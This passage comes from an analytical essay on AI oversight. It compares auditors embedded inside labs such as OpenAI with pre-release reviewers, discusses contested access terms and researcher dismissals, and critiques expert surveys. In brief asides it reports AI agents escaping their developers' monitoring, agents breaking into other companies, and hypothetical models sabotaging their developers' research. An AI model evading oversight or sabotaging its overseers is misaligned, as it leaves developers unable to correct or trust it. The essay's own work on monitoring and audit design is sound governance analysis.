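| Time | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | An employee's access has no fixed end. AEF-1 states that an evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. |
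| Models and records | Checkpoints, code, data and training results, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and some safety documents | An employee could normally use the wider codebase and read colleagues' messages. |
| Conversations | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI | An employee can approach colleagues directly. |
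| Publication | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | An employee would normally need permission to publish anything. |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI's rules on disclosures and cooling-off periods | The same rules, no payment, and OpenAI screens the team | AEF-1 has an employment check and requires disclosure of ownership by competitors. |

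Both teams have enough time by AEF-1's standard, and far more than release reviewers usually get. Their access is clearly worse than an employee's, but they have a stronger right to publish. Auditors need to see what employees see without being bound by the same duty of confidentiality, so "employee-level access" is an incomplete standard even when a company grants it in full.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or involves intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it could be unfavourable. The promise is useful, but Apollo would have trouble proving that OpenAI had broken it, since almost any training record contains some intellectual property.

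Apollo can't publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose an engineer told auditors that Larch's team had continued from the flawed February checkpoint to save money. The auditors could confirm from the training records which checkpoint the team used, but the records might not show why. If the company declined to confirm the engineer's account, the auditors could report only that it had declined and how this limited their conclusions. The rule does protect a company from having gossip and honest mistakes published.

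Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem with audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. A study found that the audits had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance.

Transluce's terms have a different weakness, because they let it see at least one internal-only model but not publish results about it. Models that the public can't use are the main reason to put auditors inside a company. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. Transluce will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

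### Complaints about the terms

Three weeks into its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo complained publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, who said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

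Apollo's complaint about OpenAI is evidence for both sides. OpenAI narrowed the work after announcing it, as critics of voluntary auditing would expect. But Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its access, and it criticised OpenAI while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation.

Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage the people with the most worrying things to report.

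Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they would investigate. Some variation in terms is reasonable, because a team that studies training needs different records from one that studies tests, but it is harder to defend giving OpenAI the final say. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, was less critical and called the projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step towards broader ones.

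OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. This is a fair defence of a first trial, but it doesn't address the criticism that Altman promised something else. OpenAI also had a new reason for caution, because California sued it that week over what the state called a loss of control of its agents, and an auditor's report could become evidence in court.

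Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it doesn't explicitly forbid control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and takes funding from their father, who may also back the company. Halfway through the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

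The example is exaggerated, but the gaps seem real, and most would be easy to close by asking more questions. His objection about future access is more serious because no disclosure form can remove an auditor's hope of being invited back. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce also founded and chairs the forum behind AEF-1. Transluce has promised to use this standard, which comes from its own network, to describe its conditions at OpenAI.

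### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, including in work involving an outside evaluator.

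Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

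Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

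OpenAI replied the next day with a statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that described a breach of trust beyond what the letter covered. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi pointed out that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three researchers what the further breach was.

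Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right, but the dismissals matter for auditors either way. An engineer who saw Korbak lose his job will think carefully before telling an assessor anything awkward, even if OpenAI had a good reason it can't disclose. A promise not to retaliate against evaluators wouldn't protect that engineer.

When the November terms came out, the three called them a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak said auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why they had to after Altman's public promise. All three have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support them on this point.

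### Remedies and their costs

The remedy with the best evidence is to pay auditors from a common fund, as in the environmental trial. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Even the lowest contribution should cover one of the Level 3 audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

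The fund would also make evaluators less reliant on charitable donations, which Koivula and Tlaie consider too unpredictable to support the field. But it wouldn't give auditors a right of access. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI but still has to ask it for access to each additional model. A voluntary fund would also last only as long as the companies kept paying into it.

If a regulator assigned the auditors, a company couldn't choose a lenient one. Raji and colleagues favour either this or a central fund, together with an oversight board that could discipline auditors. A cheaper option is to let companies keep choosing their auditors but have a public body check the auditors' work. In finance, auditors whom the American oversight board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't.

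The FRONTIER Act, which would have developers hire licensed assessors, is closer to the cheaper option. Somebody would still have to define independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop on that subject.

The main obstacle to having a government assign auditors is probably political rather than financial. The government could send friendly auditors to companies it likes and hostile ones to companies it doesn't, and the dispute over Anthropic's Fable has shown how abruptly officials may act. Audits of five frontier companies, at $5 million each, would cost $25 million a year. A regulator would also have to compete with AI companies for skilled staff and protect the secrets those staff learned.

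Banning auditors from doing other business with the companies they audit would be simple to write into a law or contract. Auditors would lose consulting income, and companies would have less choice. The ban would also rule out Accenture, and perhaps other large consultancies, at a time when qualified auditors are scarce. That is still better than accepting many more auditors whose reports nobody trusts, but governments might need to pay to train more auditors.

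To protect their secrets, the companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company, which Koivula and Tlaie list as a threat to independence, and make it harder for Apollo to compare developers. A cooling-off period before an auditor can take a job at the company would do less harm, though evaluation organizations might have to pay more to attract people willing to give up that option.

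Protection from retaliation would cost the least money of the remedies. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Employees who speak to assessors need the same protection. A company would, however, lose some freedom to dismiss people it no longer trusts, and would sometimes have to justify a dismissal to an outsider who could examine the evidence in private.

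None of this would stop a company from quietly declining to renew an agreement after a harsh report. Only a legal right of access would, and the law would have to specify which records and staff auditors can see. Otherwise a company could comply by letting auditors into its offices but showing them very little.

### Whether release reviewers are more independent

Pre-release reviewers also depend on companies when their work is voluntary. METR recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide, METR worked unpaid and approved the final text of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of early checkpoints before release since GPT-4, but these also happen at the company's invitation.

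So moving the auditors outside the company wouldn't remove the fear of losing access, but it would reduce some other kinds of dependence. A release reviewer mainly needs the model and enough time, and it is fairly obvious when a company doesn't provide them. An embedded auditor needs records that may be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice, as METR and Redwood discovered at OpenAI. Release reviewers also spend less time with the company's staff, which should make it easier to be blunt about the staff's work.

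A company knows when a release review will happen and can prepare for it. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 hospitals in England in which patients found the wards cleaner around the time of inspections. Embedded auditors who stay for months are more likely to see how a company normally behaves.

A law could require either kind of oversight, and this would help both kinds of auditor about equally. How they were chosen would still matter. If developers could pick from several licensed release reviewers, they might favour lenient ones, as car owners favour lenient inspectors. Hassabis's single, industry-funded standards body would at least prevent that.

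Release reviewers face an outside check that embedded auditors don't. Once Larch was on sale, independent researchers could repeat many of the reviewers' tests and expose an overly favourable report, although they would have to use the public version with its safeguards. They couldn't repeat an embedded team's study of the February training records. In their letter, the evaluators ask companies to embed several organisations. A second team with access to the same records could check the first team's study, provided the company didn't choose both teams.

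## How far the record shows agreement or a change of mind

In 2023, nearly everyone in one survey of AI experts wanted outsiders to audit powerful models before release. In 2026, more than 100 researchers and evaluators asked companies to let auditors work inside them. These two facts don't establish that experts have switched from favouring review before release to favouring auditors inside companies. That conclusion combines three claims: that experts agree on outside scrutiny, that they prefer one form of it, and that their preference has changed.

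There is fairly good evidence for a modest claim of agreement, but very little that experts prefer one design to the other or have changed their minds. To show agreement, researchers would need a group that fairly represents the field, a question that sceptics would answer differently from supporters, and experts who reached their views at least partly on their own. To show a preference, they would have to make experts choose between the designs, so that more of one meant less of the other. To show a change of mind, they would have to ask the same people the same question at least twice.

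### The 41 people who didn't answer

In the 2023 survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 50 of 51 respondents (98%) supported third-party model audits. One disagreed, and nobody chose "I don't know". Respondents could skip 20 of the survey's 50 statements, but not this one.

The researchers had invited 92 people, however, and 41 never answered. Support among all 92 would be 54% (50 people) if those 41 all disagreed, and 99% (91 people) if they all agreed. The ranges are much wider for the optional statements, because the views of everyone who skipped them are also unknown.

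| Statement in the 2023 survey | Agreed, of those who answered | Reported agreement | Lowest possible among the 92 | Highest possible among the 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 50 of 51 | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| More external scrutiny for more capable models | 48 of 51 | 94% | 52% | 97% |
| Third-party governance audits | 32 of 37 | 86% | 35% | 95% |
| Treating internal deployments like external ones | 28 of 36 | 78% | 30% | 91% |

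Most of the people on the list supported model audits, whatever the other 41 thought. The results don't establish the same for governance audits, the closest item in the survey to auditors inside the company. The lowest figures are very unlikely to be right, since the survey was open for less than two weeks and many of the 41 were probably too busy to answer.

These ranges apply only to the 92 people invited, and a margin of error does not reliably extend the result to AI experts in general. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who agreed and n is the number of answers. It works badly when p is this close to 100%. For 98% of 51 people, it gives a margin of about four percentage points, and therefore an impossible upper limit of 102%.

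But the margin of error formula only accounts for chance in random sampling, and the researchers didn't choose these experts at random. They picked sectors, then organisations, then people within them, and finally added some individuals. They acknowledged that the list was probably biased towards experts they knew. Suppose that 98% of the experts they knew wanted audits, but only 70% of the others did. Collecting ten times as many answers from people they knew would have shrunk the margin to about one point, but the result would still have been 98%.

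The national security survey of 2026 has the same limitation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue, and they describe only the answers they received.

The 2023 researchers can partly defend their survey by arguing that the field was small and that their 92 names covered a large share of its leading experts. If so, the survey was closer to a census than a sample, but only of specialists in the safety and governance of advanced AI. The researchers suggested that future surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power. Some of those people have worked with resident inspectors, so they may know more about embedded auditing than most AI experts.

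### Questions that almost anyone could agree with

A majority of respondents in 2023 supported 49 of the 50 practices. The exception was notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, which 42% supported. This broad support shows little about what experts would give up for any one practice, because the survey asked about each separately and mentioned no costs. A respondent could support third-party audits, bug bounties and military-grade security without deciding which a lab should pay for first.

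The way the researchers compiled the list also made agreement more likely. They drew the statements from what labs already did or planned to do, from proposals in the literature, and from conversations with experts and colleagues, so much of the list came from people who favoured the practices. Nearly every statement began "AGI labs should", and none said that labs should be free to release a model without outside review. People tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, so survey designers often reverse some of them to offset this. The researchers also didn't specify when labs should act, and they noted that some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of the time when AGI is close.

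One way to check for such effects is to ask the same question in different words. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested whether the preferences of 1,007 likely US voters about AI oversight held when the questions were reworded. The method would work just as well with experts.

Comparing surveys of different groups can also make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose 40% of lab staff and 80% of everyone else support embedded auditing, and nobody changes their mind. A survey in which half the respondents work at labs, as in 2023, would find 60% support. A survey with only 6 industry respondents out of 76, as in the 2024 study of risk measures, would find 77%. Support would appear to rise by 17 points in a year only because the second survey included a smaller share of lab staff.

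Readers of an open letter don't know how many people had the chance to sign it. The AI Evaluator Forum lists who signed the evaluators' letter but not how many declined. The roughly 100 signatures would show near-unanimity if the organisers approached 120 people, but only that 5% cared enough to sign if they approached 2,000.

Letters can also understate support, because an employee of an AI company may fully agree with a letter but not want to sign it publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology noticed a similar pattern in its own field, where strong anonymous support for regulating AI had not led to broad public calls for it.

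### How a finding about capabilities became one about deployment

A Russian news article about the 2026 national security survey is headlined *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* ("85% of national security experts demand oversight of AI before models are deployed"). Anyone who read only the headline would count the survey as strong support for review before release.

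But the researchers reported that 85% wanted oversight "before systems reach these capabilities". The article's text is roughly right, since it refers to a threshold of advanced capabilities, so only the headline is wrong. The mistake matters because a model can reach a capability long before anyone deploys it. If Larch, the model from the earlier examples, learned to break into computer networks in February and launched in June, a rule based on capabilities would require oversight by February, while a rule based on deployment could allow it to wait until June.

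Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the result in a single line, without the wording of the question, so it's hard to tell which capabilities respondents had in mind. The preceding line reports that 92% judged that AI agents can already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% that they can already match human experts on specific hacking tasks. If "these capabilities" means the ones in that line, respondents wanted oversight to begin before a point that most of them thought AI had already passed. The result would then mean that they thought oversight was late, and it would favour neither design.

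The headline also makes the group sound larger than it was. Only 42 of the 111 respondents took the cybersecurity section, and at least one of them probably skipped this question, since no whole number of people out of 42 rounds to 85%. The 85% is therefore about 35 people. The article implies that all 111 answered, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' web summary of their findings gives the percentage without mentioning the 42. Cybersecurity Dive also presents another result from that section, the split over how to regulate AI's cyber risks, as the view of all the survey's respondents.

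The institute's press release also changed the findings. It announced that 93% favoured "mandatory regulations", but in the full report 93% favoured some form of standard, and only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The press release also stated that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, but 33% was the median respondent's estimate of the chance that this would happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the survey's lead author described respondents at the launch event as "very confident" that it would happen, although the median respondent thought it more likely that it would not.

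### Whether the experts judged independently

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they all learned their opinion from the same few colleagues. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, calculated in 1785 how reliable a majority verdict is when each voter judges independently. Suppose 51 experts each have a 60% chance of being right about whether embedded auditors find more problems than release reviewers. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If they belong to five schools of thought of similar size and everyone follows their school, there are only five independent judgements, and the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If all 51 follow one person, the chance is 60%. If each expert is more likely to be wrong than right, adding independent experts makes the majority less reliable.

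Real experts fall somewhere between these cases. The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) that agreement is a good sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He proposed three conditions. The people who agree should share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their words. Their agreement should appear to rest on several kinds of evidence. They should also be socially diverse, so that a common bias or interest is unlikely to explain their agreement.

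The support for audits in 2023 only weakly meets the first two conditions. Respondents may have imagined very different audits and had little experience to draw on beyond a few cases, such as the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 before its release. By 2026 there was much more evidence, including the Hugging Face incident and METR's work inside companies. The signers of the evaluators' letter are also more diverse. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects it to transform the world quickly, both want auditors inside companies, so their agreement can't come from a shared theory about AI's speed.

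Still, some of the same people and organisations appear in several parts of the record.

| Person or organisation | Role in the surveys | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Answered the 2023 survey | Signed the evaluators' letter |
| Robert Trager | Answered the 2023 survey while at the centre that ran it | Signed the evaluators' letter; directs the Oxford initiative that helped run the thresholds survey |
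| Stephen Casper | Co-wrote the Delphi study | Signed the evaluators' letter |
| Rajiv Dattani | Took part in the Delphi study | Signed the evaluators' letter; co-founded a company that insures AI |
| Alexander Meinke | Took part in the Delphi study | Leads research at Apollo Research |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Ran the 2023 survey and contributed to both 2024 surveys | Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, signed the evaluators' letter |

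The surveys and the letter mostly record different people, though the table might suggest more overlap. Of the 33 people who let the 2023 researchers publish their names, only Russell and Trager are among the first 58 signers of the letter. More people may appear in both, since 18 respondents stayed anonymous and the letter has more than 100 signers. The two groups' views are probably similar more because they share employers, funders and reading than because some people belong to both.

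A Delphi study deliberately makes experts less independent by showing them each other's answers between rounds. Saeri and colleagues wanted experts who had misread a definition to be able to correct themselves, and kept answers anonymous to reduce the influence of famous names. The first round better shows what experts think separately, while the last shows what they think after hearing each other's reasons. Researchers who use this method to study the two oversight designs should publish the results of both rounds.

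Evaluators also have an interest in the outcome, because more evaluation gives them more work and influence. At least nine of the letter's first 58 signers work for organisations that test models, which leaves up to 49 who don't, including Geoffrey Hinton and Narayanan. A few of the others sell insurance or write standards and might also gain from more auditing. But the letter would still have broad support without anyone who could expect to be hired under it.

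Evaluators' views still matter, because the people with a stake may also know the most. Only someone who has tried to reconstruct a training run from a company's records knows how often those records have gaps. It makes sense to trust evaluators more on what they can find and how long it takes than on how much auditing the world should buy. Their views also deserve extra weight when those views go against their interests. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, limited what their own field could sell when they wrote that the two highest levels of audit were not yet feasible.

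Lab staff have a reason to oppose outside audits, because auditors would examine their employers. Yet in 2023 they supported third-party model audits almost exactly as strongly as academics and civil society did, which is probably the best piece of evidence that experts agree on outside scrutiny. But the researchers sought respondents with a record in AI safety and governance, and a safety researcher whose managers ignore her may welcome an outside audit. Engineers and executives who want to launch on time might have answered differently.

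### Whether experts prefer one design

The record contains almost no evidence on whether experts prefer review before release or auditors inside the company. In the 2023 survey, third-party model audits averaged 1.80 on a scale from −2 to 2, and third-party governance audits averaged 1.34. But governance audits only loosely resemble embedded auditing, and two of the 37 who answered chose "I don't know".

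The evaluators' letter doesn't show a preference for embedding either, since its signers call embedding a complement to other oversight. They were responding to companies that had just offered to embed evaluators, and people often discuss the terms of an offer without listing everything else they want.

Asking experts which design they prefer may also be too crude. An expert could want release review to stop customers from using a model to make weapons, and embedded auditing to stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research. If a survey allowed her only one answer, her choice would mostly reflect which danger worried her more. Two experts who agreed completely about what each design can do might then appear to disagree about which is better.

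### Other explanations for the apparent shift

The belief behind the demand for embedded auditors was already common in 2023. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 48 of 51 respondents agreed, 32 of them strongly, that labs should accept more outside scrutiny as their models become more capable. The researchers noted that it was unclear what this would involve and suggested larger teams of testers, a combination of methods, or more time. Someone who agreed in 2023 and then asked for auditors inside OpenAI after AI agents broke into other companies in 2026 would have been applying the same belief to more capable models, not changing her mind about oversight.

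Russell and Trager offer the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Their answers in 2023 were anonymous, but only one of the 51 respondents did not agree with third-party model audits, so at least one of these two agreed, and very probably both did. In 2026 both called for embedded evaluators. A company can have both third-party audits and embedded evaluators, so they may have added the second request without dropping the first.

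A change in who is speaking can also look like a change of mind. In 2023 the researchers chose whom to ask, and about half of those who answered worked at AI labs. In 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter through its own network, and none of the first 58 signers listed a frontier developer as an employer. Some of the organisations calling for embedded auditors are also new. Transluce, which chairs the forum, didn't exist in 2023.

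People also ask for what they think they can get. In 2023 no frontier developer had offered outsiders an employee's access, so an expert who wanted it might have seen no point in saying so. After Amodei and Altman promised it within days of each other, the same expert had good reason to speak up, even if her opinion of embedded auditing had not changed.

The meaning of "audit" has also changed. The 2023 survey did not define the word. Brundage and colleagues now use it for anything from a few weeks of testing to continuous inspection of a whole company, and a signatory of the White House accord could hire an accounting firm and call that an external audit. An expert who supported audits throughout might have pictured two weeks with Larch's final checkpoint in 2023 and four months with its training records in 2026. Her idea of good oversight would have changed, but a survey that used the same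 word both times would not show the change. Conversely, someone who always pictured a long stay inside the company could appear to have changed her mind when she first called it "embedded evaluation".

The record contains some changes of mind, but they mostly concern questions other than the choice between review before release and auditors inside the company. Amodei has explained why he moved from supporting transparency laws to supporting government power to block a model. He changed his view of how binding oversight should be, and he now wants both designs. In the institute's press release, Tkeshelashvili says that many national security respondents had revised their predictions about AI in recent months. This shows that these experts do change their views, but the revisions concern how fast AI is advancing, and people often misremember what they used to believe.

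She was also sure that the summer's security incidents would have influenced the results if the survey had closed later. That is plausible, but nobody has checked. The survey ended just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so the answers are an unusually clear record of what these people thought beforehand. The institute presents the survey as a baseline for future work, and it could compare views before and after the hack by asking the same 111 people the same questions again.

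Nobody can properly trace how each expert's views have changed since the 2023 survey. To protect respondents, the researchers collected names in a separate form from opinions and promised not to publish details that could identify anyone. They could survey the same 92 people again, but could compare only the totals. The audit question would also be of little use, because 50 of 51 respondents already agreed with it. Agreement could rise by only two percentage points, even if every expert had become far more enthusiastic.

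### A repeated panel that could measure a change

In a repeated panel, researchers survey the same group of experts several times. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs one on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts that began in June 2025. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments also answer the surveys. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained many of their answers in writing.

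The panel's first three rounds covered AI progress, AI in science, and AI's adoption and social effects, so they contain nothing about release review or embedded auditing. The panel would be a good place to ask about both, because it covers a wider range of fields than the 2023 survey did. It isn't wholly separate from the rest of the record, since Narayanan and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the paper about it and also signed the evaluators' letter.

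Suppose that 60 of 100 experts prefer release review one year and 50 do the next. Two ordinary surveys would show only the ten-point fall, while a panel would also show how many experts switched in each direction. If 10 switched to embedded auditing and nobody switched back, most experts have settled views and a few found an argument convincing. If 25 switched to embedded auditing and 15 switched to release review, 40% of the experts changed sides within a year, which would suggest that many of them had no firm view to begin with.

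The question has to state what each design involves and make experts give something up. It could read:

> Next year a government will pay for 100 expert evaluators to check the five largest AI developers, and it cannot hire more. Evaluators you assign to release review will get each finished model for 20 working days before its public release. Evaluators you assign to embedded teams will work inside the companies all year, with access to training records, internal logs and staff. Both groups may publish what they find, and neither can block a model. How many of the 100 would you assign to each?

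Researchers would ask this once about misuse by the public and once about models that act against their developers, since experts may divide the evaluators differently for each. Half the panel would see embedded teams mentioned first. A separate question could give both groups the power to block a model, to find out whether that changes the division. Experts should also state how sure they are, because an expert might answer "50 each" either because she has no idea or because she has thought about it and wants an even split. In Murphy and colleagues' forecasting questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

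The wording would have to stay the same every time, even if the terms became dated. Anyone whose answer had changed by more than a few evaluators would see their previous answer and choose the main reason for the change: new facts about AI models, new evidence about what evaluators can find, a different view of what companies or governments would accept, or a different reading of the question. Only a change due to new evidence about what evaluators can find would clearly be a change of mind about the designs themselves.

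Some of the change in experts' answers would be noise. Researchers could measure this noise by asking a few dozen panel members the same question again after two weeks. If an expert's answer typically changes by ten evaluators in two weeks without important news, a change of ten over a year is very little evidence of a change of mind.

Researchers would also have to track who drops out of the panel. Suppose the average number of evaluators that respondents assigned to embedded teams rose from 40 to 55 in a year, but only from 40 to 43 among people who answered both times. Most of the apparent shift would then come from changes in who answered. Staff at AI companies might be especially likely to drop out if their employers were in a public dispute with auditors, so researchers should report results for these staff separately.

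Murphy and colleagues mostly ask their panel for forecasts, which researchers can later compare with what happened. Preferences can't be checked this way, but the panel could also be asked for a forecast about the two oversight designs. Each expert could estimate the chance that an embedded team would find more deliberately planted flaws than release reviewers with the same number of working days. If a developer ran that trial, researchers could see which experts had been right, and whether those with a stake in auditing had forecast the result more or less accurately than the rest.
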